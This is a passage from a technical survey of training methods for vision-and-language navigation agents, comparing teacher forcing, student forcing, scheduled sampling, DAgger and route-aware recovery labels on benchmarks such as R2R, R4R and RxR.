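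Student-forced agents take less direct routes when they succeed. Dividing SPL by SR gives the average efficiency of the successful walks, which is 1 if all of them were as short as possible. For Zhang and colleagues' agents in unseen buildings, this is 0.95 with teacher forcing and 0.83 with student forcing. For Li and colleagues' BERT agents, it is 0.92 and 0.82. Since R2R reference routes are shortest paths, a successful walk with an efficiency near 1 probably followed the described route or stayed close to it. So the teacher-forced agents' successes were probably mostly along the route, while student forcing produced more successes that included detours. Some of those detours will be recoveries from a wrong turn, but neither SR nor SPL distinguishes these from aimless wandering that succeeded by chance.

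The first R2R experiment doesn't fit this account. In unseen buildings, the student-forced agent walked less than the teacher-forced one (8.4 m against 10.7 m). The experiment used the six-move version, in which turning the camera also counts as a move, so the distance walked is only loosely related to the number of decisions.

Li and colleagues also object to the labels. Sampled moves can take the agent so far off the route that the instruction no longer applies. If the instruction is "turn left at the sofa and enter the bedroom" and the agent has wandered out to the terrace, the shortest path to the goal may go through a side door that the instruction never mentions. The label is then correct for reaching the goal but has no basis in the instruction. Training on many such labels could teach the policy to head for likely goals and ignore the instruction.

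Student forcing is also inefficient at the start of training. A typical viewpoint has about four neighbours, so a panoramic agent has roughly five options at each step, counting the stop. An untrained agent that picks each option with equal probability completes a route of five moves and a stop without error about once in 15,600 attempts, whereas with teacher forcing it sees the whole route every time.

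*Breaking Down the Task* (2023), which trains agents for household work, calls student forcing nontrivial when the agent also handles objects, because its actions change the environment. An agent that enters the wrong room can walk back along the graph, but one that picks up the wrong cup has altered the scene, and recorded images no longer match it. The paper's method combines teacher forcing and student forcing, and lets the agent sample only navigation moves in the student-forcing phase.

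### Flipping a coin at every step

If teacher forcing gives short walks that break down after an error, and student forcing gives robust but long ones, it makes sense to try both at once. Li and colleagues adapted scheduled sampling for this purpose and called the result stochastic sampling. At each step:

a = δ · a_T + (1 − δ) · a_S,

where a_T is the teacher's move, a_S is a move sampled from the policy, and δ is 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. In other words, a coin decides who makes the next move. The label is the teacher's move either way. Unlike Bengio and colleagues, they kept ε constant throughout training.

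Suppose, for example, that ε = 0.5, so that the teacher and the agent are equally likely to choose each move. If an untrained agent picks at random among five options, each move is correct with probability 0.6 (0.5 from the teacher's moves and 0.1 from the agent's lucky guesses), and all six decisions are correct about once in 21 attempts. Later in training, when the agent goes wrong, the teacher's next turn brings it a step closer to the goal. The chance that the agent makes four moves in a row without the teacher is one in sixteen. The agent therefore sees many small deviations and their corrections, but it rarely gets to the terrace.

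The results in unseen buildings, with teacher forcing, student forcing and the coin in that order, were:

| Language encoder | Success (%) | SPL | Distance walked (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 42 / 40 / 53 | 0.39 / 0.31 / 0.48 | 9.9 / 13.2 / 10.7 |
| GPT | 49 / 49 / 56 | 0.46 / 0.41 / 0.51 | 9.4 / 13.1 / 10.8 |
| BERT | 51 / 51 / 59 | 0.47 / 0.42 / 0.55 | 9.6 / 13.1 / 10.1 |

Choosing between teacher forcing and student forcing by coin flip kept the advantages of both in these experiments. With each of the three encoders, its success rate was 7 to 11 points higher than that of the better pure regime. The efficiency of its successful walks was 0.91 to 0.93, about the same as with teacher forcing (0.92 to 0.94) and well above student forcing (0.78 to 0.84). In seen buildings, its success rate was within 2 points of student forcing's with the pretrained encoders and 5 points higher with the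 LSTM.

Li and colleagues' headline agent, with 59% success and an SPL of 0.55, reads all three instructions for a route at once. Zhang and colleagues point this out and give its result with a single instruction as 49% and 0.45. The BERT row above has the headline figures, so the ablation presumably used three instructions as well. That shouldn't favour one regime over another in any obvious way, but none of these papers tests whether the coin's advantage is as large when the agent has only one instruction.

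The result also seems to contradict Anderson and colleagues, who found that scheduled sampling did worse than always sampling. But the early agents took up to 20 small steps, while the panoramic ones took at most about seven, and Li and colleagues hold that sequence length determines which regime is better. The schedules also differ. Lowering ε brings training close to always sampling by the end, whereas a constant ε keeps the teacher involved throughout. Without numbers for the earlier experiment, we can't tell which difference was responsible.

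### Alternating whole walks

Zhang and colleagues mixed the regimes at a coarser level. Their program alternates between teacher forcing and student forcing from one training batch to the next, so either the teacher or the agent makes all the moves in a given walk.

This is close to flipping a coin once per caption, which worked very badly for Bengio and colleagues. One difference is that the alternation is fixed, but the more important one is probably that the labels change with the agent's position. After an early mistake, the agent receives labels that lead back to the goal, whereas a captioning model keeps receiving targets from a sentence it has left.

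The second part of their method is adversarial. It builds on professor forcing, an earlier technique for recurrent networks, and it adds a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator reads the sequence of the agent's internal memory states during a walk and estimates whether the walk came from teacher forcing or from student forcing. Each training iteration then works as follows:

1. The agent processes the batch in both modes, which gives two sets of memory states and two cross-entropy losses.
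2. If it is teacher forcing's turn, the program updates the agent with the teacher-forcing loss.
3. The program updates the discriminator so that it tells the two kinds of walk apart more reliably.
4. The program updates the agent again, this time so that its memory states in student forcing look to the discriminator like those in teacher forcing.
5. The next iteration swaps the roles, using the student-forcing loss and pushing the teacher-forced states to resemble the student-forced ones.

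Professor forcing pushes only in the direction of step 4. The idea behind both is that if the agent's memory behaves the same way whoever chooses the moves, the change from training to testing should disturb it less. Zhang and colleagues trained the same network with each scheme:

| Training | Seen success | Unseen success | Unseen SPL | Unseen distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 58.6% | 50.0% | 0.475 | 9.3 m |
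| Student forcing | 72.2% | 56.2% | 0.469 | 13.6 m |
| Professor forcing | 58.6% | 49.0% | 0.467 | 9.2 m |
| Alternating | 70.3% | 57.6% | 0.491 | 13.1 m |
| Alternating and adversarial | 73.2% | 59.3% | 0.514 | 12.6 m |

The full method raised success in unseen buildings by 9 points over teacher forcing, but student forcing alone accounted for most of that gain. Alternation added 1.4 points to student forcing and the discriminator another 1.7, each about one standard error for two agents tested on 2,349 instructions. The combined gain of 3 points is more believable, and SPL rose at both stages. Professor forcing brought no improvement. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its one-way design, which makes the agent resemble a teacher-forced one and so misses the benefits of student forcing.

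The full method's walks were still long, at 12.6 m, which is much closer to student forcing than to teacher forcing. The efficiency of its successful walks is 0.87. Li and colleagues' coin produced shorter walks, of 10 to 11 m. The networks differ too much to show that the coin is the reason, but it plausibly is. In alternation, movement is still entirely unsupervised in half of all training walks, so the agent can go as far astray as before, whereas the coin cuts nearly every excursion short.

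Zhang and colleagues also varied how often the program switches regimes. Short intervals gave similar results, and longer ones lowered SPL. They then applied the whole scheme to two older agents, trained without synthetic instructions. Success in unseen buildings rose from 27.4% to 33.7% for Speaker-Follower and from 42.6% to 44.2% for Self-Monitoring, and both agents took shorter walks. The gain for Self-Monitoring is again within the range of chance, and their versions of both agents scored differently from those in the original publications.

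### What researchers use now

Few current systems use either regime alone. A 2022 survey by Gu and colleagues still described student forcing as a frequently used strategy. *Think Global, Act Local* (Chen, Guhur and colleagues, 2022) reported that most earlier agents had combined behavioural cloning with reinforcement learning, but it left out reinforcement learning because it is hard to use when rewards are sparse. Its agent, DUET, first learns from expert routes by teacher forcing, along with some auxiliary language and vision tasks. In a second stage, DUET samples walks from its own policy, and a program with access to the graph then labels each place it visits. This stage is essentially student forcing, except that the agent can choose any unvisited place on the map it has built so far, not only a neighbouring one. *NavQ* (2025) still uses the same approach for its final stage.

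*Learning Goal-Oriented Vision-and-Language Navigation with Self-Improving Demonstrations at Scale* (2025) still alternates between teacher forcing on demonstrations and student forcing with shortest-path labels. It uses them to fine-tune an agent that has to find a target object from a short description. After the first round, the demonstrations are no longer all shortest paths, because they include successful routes that the agent found by exploring.

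Large vision-language models are usually trained in the same order, but the agent's own walks are collected in bulk rather than sampled anew for every update. In this method, called DAgger (dataset aggregation), researchers let a trained policy walk through the training buildings, label the places it visits, and add the result to the expert data. *Progress-Think* (2025) uses 1.2 million pairs of states and actions from annotated routes and 500,000 samples from exploratory walks. *Dual-Anchoring* (2026) starts with about 335,000 expert trajectories and adds 240,000 DAgger walks in a second stage to reduce exposure bias. *From Routes to Steps* (2026) also begins with expert paths, then trains on a mixture of expert and corrective samples. *SimpleVLN* (2026) adds reinforcement learning as a third stage after imitation and DAgger.

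Plain teacher forcing is still in use. *PGN* (2026) adapts a 7-billion-parameter language model to navigation using 19,699 expert trajectories containing nearly 1.6 million camera frames. Its data pipeline could collect the agent's own trajectories for DAgger, but *PGN* keeps the expert in control throughout, so the model never trains on its own mistakes.

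## What does DAgger add?

DAgger is older than vision-and-language navigation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed it as a general way to learn from an expert that can answer questions during training. It works in rounds:

1. In the first round, the expert makes every move. At each state it reaches, the program records the state and the expert's move. For a navigation agent, the state is the instruction plus the views and moves so far.
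2. The program trains a policy on these records.
3. In round i, the policy and the expert share the walking. At each step the expert chooses the move with probability β_i, and otherwise the policy does.
4. At every state on these walks, the program records the move the expert would make there, even if the policy made a different one. It adds these records to the dataset.
5. The program trains the next policy on the whole dataset, including the records from all earlier rounds.
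6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat. At the end, the program keeps the policy that did best on validation data.

The mixing probability β_i starts at 1 and falls. One schedule is β_i = p^(i−1), so with p = 0.5 the expert makes all the moves in the first round, half in the second and fewer than 1% in the eighth. The simplest version sets β to 0 after the first round, so the expert only supplies labels from then on. Ross and colleagues say this version often works best in practice.

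In the earlier doorway example, if the first policy wrongly enters the kitchen, the dataset still contains the label that leads back to the hallway in round ten, even if the policy stopped making that mistake in round three.

### The difference from student forcing

Student forcing uses the same kind of label, but the agent makes every move and the program discards each walk after one update. DAgger keeps every walk until training ends and can let the expert steer. If β is 0 after the first round, the only important difference is the growing dataset. In the coin-flip method of Li and colleagues (2019), by contrast, the teacher steers for a fixed share of the moves but the program keeps no dataset.

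Because DAgger keeps old walks, the agent practises on mistakes it may no longer make. If every round adds the same number of walks, only a tenth of the data in round ten comes from the latest policy. Early policies can also waste much of the data by wandering into states that a better policy would never visit. Ross and colleagues give this as the reason for letting the expert steer part of the time in early rounds.

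### The guarantee

As an earlier section explained, a cloned policy with error rate ε on the expert's states can make up to T²ε mistakes in a walk of T moves. DAgger's bound replaces one factor T with u, the recoverability parameter from that section, measured here as the most that one wrong move can add to the expected cost. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the trained policies satisfies

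J(π) ≤ J(π*) + u·T·ε_N + a constant.

Here J is the expected total cost of a walk, π* is the expert, and ε_N is the average loss of the single policy that best fits the data from all N rounds. With T = 55, ε_N = 0.01 and u = 4 (a mistake adds at most four moves), the middle term is 2.2, while the cloning bound for the same error rate is about 30.

The proof treats training as a repeated game. In each round, the program picks a policy and then measures its loss on that round's walks. Retraining on all the data amounts to picking the policy with the lowest total loss so far, a strategy known as follow-the-leader. For suitable loss functions, the average loss under this strategy approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight, and the gap shrinks roughly as 1/N. Each policy's loss is measured on walks that it had not trained on and, once β is small, had generated itself. The policies'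 average loss on their own states is therefore close to ε_N, and at least one policy does no worse than this average.

The argument depends on several assumptions, which navigation meets only in part:

- **The loss must be bounded and strongly convex** (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum). This can hold for the simple linear models in the original experiments. The cross-entropy loss of a deep network has no upper limit and is not convex in the weights.
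- **Each round must have unlimited walks.** With only a few walks per round, the number of rounds in the proof grows with u²T². For 55 moves, T² is about 3,000, while the navigation experiments described below ran ten rounds at most.
- **Some single policy must match the expert on all the data.** Otherwise ε_N is large and the bound is useless. An expert that knows where the goal is may know the way out of a room when nothing in the room or the instruction reveals it.
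- **The expert must be able to recover cheaply from the agent's mistakes.** This holds for most wrong turns in R2R but not for a mistaken "stop".

The proof also doesn't require DAgger's aggregated dataset, since it works for any online learning method whose average regret goes to zero. For convex losses, one such method takes a small step on the newest batch and then discards it, much as student forcing does. The theory therefore gives little reason to prefer DAgger to student forcing in navigation, and the case for DAgger depends on experimental results and how much computation it needs.

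### What an expert never demonstrates

The original DAgger experiments show why more expert data may not help. In a kart-racing game, a person provided the correct steering for each image, and a simple linear model learned to imitate it. When trained only on the person's laps, the model did not improve with more data, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, the kart no longer fell off the track.

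In a Mario game, the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy never learned what to do when Mario was right against one, and he often got stuck there. DAgger's policies got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those states. Giving the expert some control after the first round helped slightly here. Mario travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage with β halving each round, compared with 2,980 when the expert had no control after the first round. Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Ross and colleagues suggest that the expert freed Mario often enough to collect more varied data.

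### Navigation without the graph

*Beyond the Nav-Graph* (Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues, 2020) moved R2R into continuous 3D environments, where an agent can get stuck on furniture much as Mario did on obstacles. At each step the agent moves forward 0.25 m, turns 15 degrees or stops, and an average route takes about 55 actions.

Krantz and colleagues trained agents by teacher forcing, with extra weight on steps where the action changes, and compared them with agents trained with DAgger. For DAgger, they collected walks in sets of 5,000. In the nth set, the expert chose each move with probability 0.75ⁿ. After each set, the agent trained for four passes over all the walks collected so far. Training used six to ten sets, depending on the model.

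The table gives results in unseen buildings. nDTW (normalised dynamic time warping) is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a walk follows the reference route, including the order of places. The last agent first trained on about 150,000 synthetic routes, with an additional loss that taught it to estimate its progress along the route.

| Agent | Success without / with DAgger | SPL without / with | nDTW without / with |
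|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 20% / 26% | 0.18 / 0.23 | 0.43 / 0.48 |
| Network with attention to words and images | 23% / 27% | 0.22 / 0.25 | 0.47 / 0.48 |
| Same attention network, with the extra training | 24% / 32% | 0.22 / 0.30 | 0.46 / 0.51 |

DAgger improved every agent on every measure. Success rose by 4 to 8 points, which is unlikely to be chance, since the standard error of these differences would be about 1.4 points if the 1,839 test episodes were independent. In seen buildings the gains were 9, 6 and 10 points. The benefit therefore carried over to new buildings better than the benefit of student forcing did on the graph. This is probably because agents in continuous environments also learn from their mistakes how to get away from a wall or a chair, which is useful in any building.

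The nDTW scores also rose, so the agents followed the described routes more closely. But the rise is only 0.01 for the attention network without extra training. Every R2R route is also a shortest path, so an agent that gets better at reaching the goal will usually improve its nDTW too. Krantz and colleagues used the unseen validation buildings to decide when to stop training, which probably makes all the scores in the table too high.

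The expert kept choosing some of the moves for longer than one might expect from the formula. In the tenth set it still chose each move with probability 0.056, or about three moves in a 55-move walk, and only about 4% of walks that long would contain no expert move. The dataset therefore consisted mostly of mistakes that the expert soon interrupted.

Reusing the walks also reduced the amount of simulation needed. On the R2R graph, a program can process all 10,800 panoramas once in advance, but a continuous simulator has to render a new image at every step. Krantz and colleagues' schedule collects 50,000 walks over ten rounds and trains on each one 22 times on average. Student forcing would need a new walk each time, or 1.1 million in total.

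### DUET's demonstrator

Chen and colleagues describe the second training stage of DUET, their map-building agent, as similar to DAgger. A program they call a "pseudo interactive demonstrator" labels the agent's walks. For each unvisited place on the agent's map, it adds the distance from the agent to that place and the distance from there to the goal, and the place with the lowest sum becomes the label. Suppose one unvisited place is 2 m away and 10 m from the goal, while another is 6 m back along the agent's path and 4 m from the goal. The second has the lower sum, 10 m instead of 12 m, so it becomes the label and the agent learns to turn back.

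At each update, DUET's loss combines these labels on a newly sampled walk with the usual teacher-forcing loss on the reference route. Unlike DAgger, the program doesn't store earlier walks, but the teacher-forcing loss keeps expert routes in training throughout.

Chen and colleagues tested this stage on REVERIE, a dataset whose instructions mainly describe a target object and its location. In unseen buildings, pretraining alone gave a success rate of 36.8% and an SPL of 0.27. Further training with reinforcement learning raised these to 42.4% and 0.33, while training with the demonstrator instead raised them to 47.0% and 0.34. The demonstrator's gain over reinforcement learning came almost entirely from more successes, not shorter paths. REVERIE instructions describe little of the route, so this comparison can't show which method is better at teaching an agent to follow one. On R2R, DUET's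 success rate in unseen buildings was 72%, 6 points above the previous best, but its SPL was about the same as earlier agents'. Chen and colleagues attribute the similar SPL to backtracking, which a map encourages.

### A large gain in a few buildings

The largest reported effect of DAgger in navigation comes from *DAgger Diffusion Navigation* (Shi, Deng and colleagues, 2025). Its agent, DifNav, uses a diffusion policy, which produces a move by starting from random numbers and removing noise over several steps. This kind of policy can represent several good moves at once, such as passing a table on the left or on the right. An agent trained to predict a single average move might walk into the table.

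Shi and colleagues trained DifNav on expert routes, ran five rounds of DAgger and then fine-tuned it on the collected walks. The expert's label was the move that kept the agent closest to the reference route. They tested different fixed probabilities that the expert would steer:

| Training | Success | SPL | Collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without DAgger | 21.0% | 0.16 | 238 |
| DAgger, expert steers 10% | 83.3% | 0.71 | 14 |
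| DAgger, expert steers 25% | 76.2% | 0.75 | 15 |
| DAgger, expert steers 50% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 17 |
| DAgger, expert steers 75% | 63.8% | 0.61 | 16 |

An agent that collides 238 times per episode is mostly stuck, so much of what agents learned from DAgger here was probably obstacle avoidance. The comparison of steering rates agrees with the earlier results on the graph. The agent that steered itself most succeeded most often, but its successful walks were less direct, with an efficiency of 0.85 compared with 0.99 at 25% expert steering.

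Shi and colleagues chose one building for each of three types (open areas, narrow spaces and stairs) and trained a separate model on each building's data alone, so the 62-point jump doesn't estimate what DAgger would add on the full benchmark. With so little expert data, cloning was unusually likely to do poorly. The test sets also seem to have been small. Nearly all the success rates reported for single buildings are multiples of 1/15 or 1/21, which suggests that each building had only 15 or 21 test episodes, or five or seven routes with three instructions each.

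### Training on failed walks

Instead of labelling every place the agent visits, newer systems often look for the places where it went wrong. Yu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *CorrectNav*, start from a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model that they have already fine-tuned on expert routes. Each further round works as follows:

1. The program runs the model on its own training instructions and keeps the failed walks.
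2. For each failed walk, it finds the first position that is farther than a set distance from the reference route. This marks where the model began to deviate.
3. It finds the nearest point on the reference route and the next reference point after it. A planner then computes a path from the agent's position through that point and all the remaining ones to the goal.
4. The model trains on the moves of this recovery path, with its own earlier walk as history.
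5. Another large model writes descriptions of the images around the deviation, along with questions and answers about them, and the navigation model trains on these too.

If an agent in a hallway turns into the kitchen one door too early, the correction starts near the kitchen door and leads back to the described route. The agent never practises getting back from the far side of the kitchen, because the planner takes over as soon as the deviation is large enough. This resembles DAgger with an expert that waits for the first serious mistake and then steers to the end. Unlike DAgger, the program collects a new set of corrections each round and trains on part of it plus some of the original expert data, so earlier corrections are not kept.

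Yu and colleagues tested each component in the first round by removing it. On the continuous version of R2R, success in unseen buildings was 63.0% with everything included, 59.2% without the recovery paths and 60.1% without the image descriptions and questions. The recovery paths therefore add about 4 points when the other parts remain, and they add 2.4 points on RxR-CE, a similar benchmark with longer instructions. These effects are modest, similar in size to DAgger's effect on Krantz and colleagues' attention network, and they reflect only one part of the correction method.

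### Preparing an agent for reinforcement learning

Recent researchers also use DAgger as a stage between imitation learning and reinforcement learning. In *GN0*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first train a vision-language model on ideal paths from a planner, then collect 284,000 samples from the model's own walks, with the same kind of planner acting as the expert. Before moving to reinforcement learning, they train on these samples for only five passes at a low learning rate, because they want to broaden the model's behaviour rather than fit the corrections perfectly.

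They report that reinforcement learning without the DAgger stage brought no meaningful improvement, and suggest that this is because the model is too certain after supervised training. In their reinforcement learning, the model gives eight answers to each prompt, and the training program compares their rewards. Suppose each answer has six moves and the model gives its preferred move a probability of 0.99 each time. In about 62% of cases, the model then makes its preferred move all 48 times, so the eight answers are identical and there is no difference in reward to learn from. At a probability of 0.9, this happens less than 1% of the time. On this account, DAgger's corrections help partly by making the model less certain and partly by showing it how to recover.

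### Rounds, maps and people

DAgger adds work because every round requires running the policy in a simulator and obtaining the expert's labels. For CorrectNav, the initial fine-tuning took 80 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, and each correction round took another 20. Its scores on both benchmarks rose for three rounds and fell in the fourth, so Yu and colleagues stopped after four rounds, which together had taken as long as the initial fine-tuning.

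Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ReflectVLN* that repeated sampling is expensive and hard to scale, so they use a single round. When their agent fails or strays far from the route, an expert with access to the environment's graph computes a recovery path. A language model describes what the agent should have done, and a program checks each description against the expert's moves and the recorded images, repairing or discarding any that are inconsistent. They add the resulting 100,000 or so samples to about 1.5 million expert samples.

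The resulting system consists of two 3-billion-parameter models. One chooses the movements and signals when the agent has finished a subtask or left the route. The other then writes the next subtask or a correction. The descriptions of recoveries train the second model to write these corrections, which DAgger's move labels alone could not do.

| System | Success on R2R-CE | Success on RxR-CE |
|---|---|---|
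| CorrectNav, one round | 63.0% | 63.1% |
| CorrectNav, three rounds | 65.1% | 69.3% |
| ReflectVLN, one round | 62.8% | 66.0% |

Wang and colleagues list CorrectNav's first-round result on R2R-CE as 61.4%, which would put ReflectVLN ahead, but the CorrectNav paper reports 63.0%, which makes the two about equal. On RxR-CE, ReflectVLN is ahead after one round, but CorrectNav is ahead after two more. Both do better than StreamVLN, an earlier single-camera model, for which they report 56.9% on R2R-CE and 52.9% on RxR-CE. That lead can't be credited to the corrections alone, because the systems also differ in their networks and training data. None of ReflectVLN's ablations removes the recovery data, so how much that data contributes to its results is unknown.

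It is also unclear whether a single round saves computing. Training ReflectVLN took 76 hours on 32 H20 processors, or about 2,400 processor-hours. CorrectNav's initial training and three correction rounds took about 1,100 processor-hours on A100s. The chips differ, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that a single round reduced the computing needed to train the whole system.

Expert labels take almost no effort to get in a simulator, because a planner with the full map can label any position. In a building without such a map, a person would have to label them. The kart experiment shows that this can work on a small scale. The game recorded about 1,000 steering values per lap at five per second, so 15 laps would take about 50 minutes. Ten rounds of Krantz and colleagues' schedule would need about 2.75 million labels if each walk had 55 moves, or roughly 150 hours at the same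 pace. Correcting only serious failures is much less work. At that pace, a person could label a set the size of ReflectVLN's recovery data in under six hours, if each sample needed only one label.

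## What should the teacher say once the agent is off the route?

Student forcing and DAgger need a label for any place the agent might reach. In most of the experiments described so far, the label was the first move of the shortest path to the goal. The program that computes it, the shortest-path teacher, uses a map and the goal's location but not the instruction.

This works only if the shortest way to the goal is also the way the instruction describes. In R2R that is true while the agent stays on the reference route, but it may not be true elsewhere. In the earlier example, the instruction was to turn left at the sofa and enter the bedroom, but the label for an agent on the terrace led through a side door that is not in the instruction.

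### Labels in the ring

In the ring-shaped building from the first section, the conflict begins before the agent makes a mistake. The six viewpoints are 4 m apart. The agent starts at viewpoint 0, and the instruction describes the long way round to viewpoint 5, which is next to 0.

| Agent at | Distance to 5 by way of 0 | Distance to 5 by way of 4 | Shortest-path label | Move the instruction describes |
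|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 m | 20 m | go to 5 | go to 1 |
| 1 | 8 m | 16 m | go back to 0 | go to 2 |
| 2 | 12 m | 12 m | either way | go to 3 |
| 3 | 16 m | 8 m | go to 4 | go to 4 |
| 4 | 20 m | 4 m | go to 5 | go to 5 |

The shortest-path teacher's labels contradict the instruction at viewpoints 0 and 1. At viewpoint 2 the two routes are equally long, so the label depends on how the program breaks ties. Its labels match the instruction only at viewpoints 3 and 4, which an agent that had learnt the label at 0 would never reach.

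Suppose the agent at 0 gives a probability of 0.9 to the move the instruction describes and 0.1 to the shortcut. Its loss is −log 0.1, or 2.3. If the probabilities were swapped, the loss would be 0.11, so training pushes the agent towards the shortcut. Only the words about the lift at the end help it predict the label, and the words about the corridor are misleading at 0 and 1. The agent learns from these labels to work out where the instruction ends and take the quickest way there.

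Such routes are common in R4R, a dataset of longer, winding routes made by joining R2R paths. Kurita and Cho (2020) point out in *Generative Language-Grounded Policy in Vision-and-Language Navigation with Bayes' Rule* that the shortest distance from start to goal in R4R can be zero. A shortest-path teacher would then label the first decision "stop", before the agent had followed any of the instruction.

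In R2R itself, the conflict on the route is rare. *Language-Aligned Waypoint (LAW) Supervision for Vision-and-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (Raychaudhuri, Wani and colleagues, 2021) compared each reference route in the continuous version of R2R with the shortest path to its goal. The two were clearly different (an nDTW below 0.8) in only about 6% of episodes. They probably differ because the reference routes are shortest only among paths along the graph, while an agent that walks freely can cut between viewpoints that the graph doesn't link.

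### Leading the agent back

The obvious repair is to replace the goal with a point on the reference route. Kurita and Cho did this for student forcing on R4R, with two rules:

1. If the agent is at a viewpoint on the reference route, the label is the next move along the route, or "stop" at its end.
2. If the agent is off the route, the program picks a viewpoint on the route as a temporary goal, and the label leads there. The program may not pick a viewpoint that is far out of order.

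The restriction in the second rule matters because an R4R route can double back. The viewpoint nearest to a lost agent may belong to the last part of the route, and sending the agent there would skip the middle of the instruction. R4R routes can also pass through the same place twice, so the program counts visits. If the route crosses a hall twice and leaves by a different door each time, the program labels the agent's first visit with the first door and any later visit with the second.

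During this training the agent made about one move in three, and the teacher made the rest. Kurita and Cho compared the method with ordinary supervised training on the reference routes, using two kinds of network. The usual kind takes the instruction as input and scores each possible move. The other, which they call generative, estimates how probable the words of the instruction would be given each possible move, and picks the move that makes them most probable.

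The table gives results in unseen buildings. CLS (coverage weighted by length score) measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the reference route a walk covers, and is lower if the walk is much longer or shorter than the route. The last column is the average nDTW of successful walks only, calculated from the published scores.

| Network and training | Success | Distance walked | CLS | nDTW | nDTW of successes |
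|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, supervised | 17.2% | 20.0 m | 0.446 | 0.305 | 0.59 |
| Usual, route-aware labels | 21.1% | 29.2 m | 0.385 | 0.282 | 0.55 |
| Generative, supervised | 19.3% | 19.7 m | 0.479 | 0.325 | 0.63 |
| Generative, route-aware labels | 25.5% | 22.8 m | 0.471 | 0.348 | 0.64 |

The labels were meant to keep the agent on the route, but they mostly improved success. With the usual network, both route scores, CLS and nDTW, fell and the walks grew by 9 m, much as student forcing lengthened walks on R2R. With the generative network, CLS hardly changed, nDTW rose by 0.02, and successful walks followed the route about as closely as before. In seen buildings, both scores rose with both networks, so the agents learned to follow the route better in places they knew.

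The experiment doesn't show whether these labels are better than shortest-path labels, because Kurita and Cho didn't train an agent by student forcing with the shortest-path teacher. The extra successes could come from letting the agent make some of its own moves.

### Heading for the nearest waypoint

Raychaudhuri and colleagues ran the missing comparison in continuous environments. They kept the attention network and training schedule of Krantz and colleagues, with synthetic routes first and DAgger afterwards, and changed only the labels. At each step, their program finds the waypoint on the reference route nearest to the agent and uses the first move of the shortest path to it as the label.

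Taken literally, this rule would turn the agent back whenever it had just passed a waypoint, because that waypoint would still be the nearest. Elsewhere they say the label leads towards the next waypoint, so the program presumably switches to the following one once the agent reaches a waypoint.

The rule also ignores the order of the waypoints. If an agent in the ring takes the shortcut from 0 to 5, the nearest waypoint is the goal, so the label is "stop", even though the agent has skipped nearly the whole route. Kurita and Cho's first rule gives the same label there, because viewpoint 5 is on the route. This probably does little harm in training, since the label at 0 now leads to 1 and the agent should soon stop taking the shortcut.

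Raychaudhuri and colleagues also varied the number of waypoints and mixed their labels with shortest-path labels. For the mixtures, they first trained the agent on shortest-path labels and then used both kinds in the DAgger stage. The last column gives the share of waypoints that the agent came within 0.5 m of. All results are for unseen buildings.

| Labels lead to | Success | SPL | nDTW | Waypoints reached |
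|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal only | 29% | 0.27 | 0.50 | 41% |
| Two waypoints, 5 m apart | 33% | 0.30 | 0.52 | 44% |
| The R2R viewpoints, about six per route | 35% | 0.31 | 0.54 | 47% |
| Waypoints every 0.25 m | 32% | 0.30 | 0.53 | 44% |
| Goal and viewpoints, losses added | 27% | 0.25 | 0.51 | 45% |
| Goal or viewpoints, chosen at random | 32% | 0.29 | 0.53 | 46% |

With the R2R viewpoints as waypoints, the agent did better than the goal-trained agent on every measure, so keeping to the route did not lower its success. The 6-point gain is about four standard errors if the 1,839 episodes are independent.

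The gain is also too large to come only from episodes where the described route differs clearly from the shortest path. Those make up about 6% of the data, so the new labels would have had to turn nearly all of them from failures into successes. Most of the gain must come from episodes where the two teachers' routes are nearly the same and the teachers differ mainly in how they bring back an agent that has left the route. This is the best evidence in these experiments that the label matters once the agent is off the route.

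The evidence about fidelity is less clear. The nDTW of successful walks, calculated as before, is about 0.83 for both agents. Nearly all of the rise in average nDTW came from more walks succeeding, since a successful walk scores much higher than a failed one. The waypoint labels therefore helped more walks reach the goal along the route, but did not make the successful ones follow it more closely.

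There are two further reasons for caution. The goal-trained agent reached 29% here, but Krantz and colleagues had reported 32% for a similar one, so the gain over the best earlier result is closer to 3 points. On the test set, both agents had a success rate of 28% and an SPL of 0.25, though the waypoint-trained agent came near the goal slightly more often (38% of walks against 36%). The test server doesn't report nDTW, so these results don't show whether the waypoint-trained agent kept closer to the route in the test buildings.

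The mixtures did no better than waypoint labels alone, and adding the two losses was worse than using only the goal. Adding them might hurt because, when the two teachers disagree, the summed loss is −log p − log q, where p and q are the probabilities of the two moves. Since p + q is at most 1, this loss is smallest when both are one half. At viewpoint 0 in the ring, the policy that minimizes it would follow the instruction half the time and take the shortcut the other half.

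The number of waypoints mattered less. With two waypoints, the agent gained 4 of the 6 extra points, and the densest set was no better than the sparsest. An R2R instruction has about three parts on average, such as "climb up the stairs", and one part often covers several viewpoints. A few waypoints may therefore be enough to specify the route.

A second experiment used RxR, a dataset whose routes are deliberately not shortest paths. All the agents mostly failed in unseen buildings, with success rates of 6% for goal labels, 10% for the viewpoints and 8% for the dense waypoints. Their nDTW scores were 0.36, 0.37 and 0.38 respectively. Training used only teacher forcing, so the agents never left the teacher's path, and the experiment tests which path the teacher should choose more than how it should guide an agent back to that path.

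### Rewinding the walk

Leading the agent back to the route has a problem of its own. If the instruction is "walk straight" and the agent has turned into a side room, the label is to turn round, which isn't in the instruction either. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nipping the Drift in the Bud*, call this instruction-state misalignment and argue that it confuses the agent about what the words mean. Their method, BudVLN, never trains the agent on the way back. It rewinds the walk to before the mistake and trains on the correct continuation from there. For each training instruction:

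1. The agent makes one walk, always taking its most probable move.
2. The program checks for four kinds of failure. The agent may be more than 3 m from the reference route or facing more than 120 degrees away from it, it may have reached no new waypoint for 60 steps, it may have stopped more than 3 m from the goal, or it may have reached the goal and failed to stop there.
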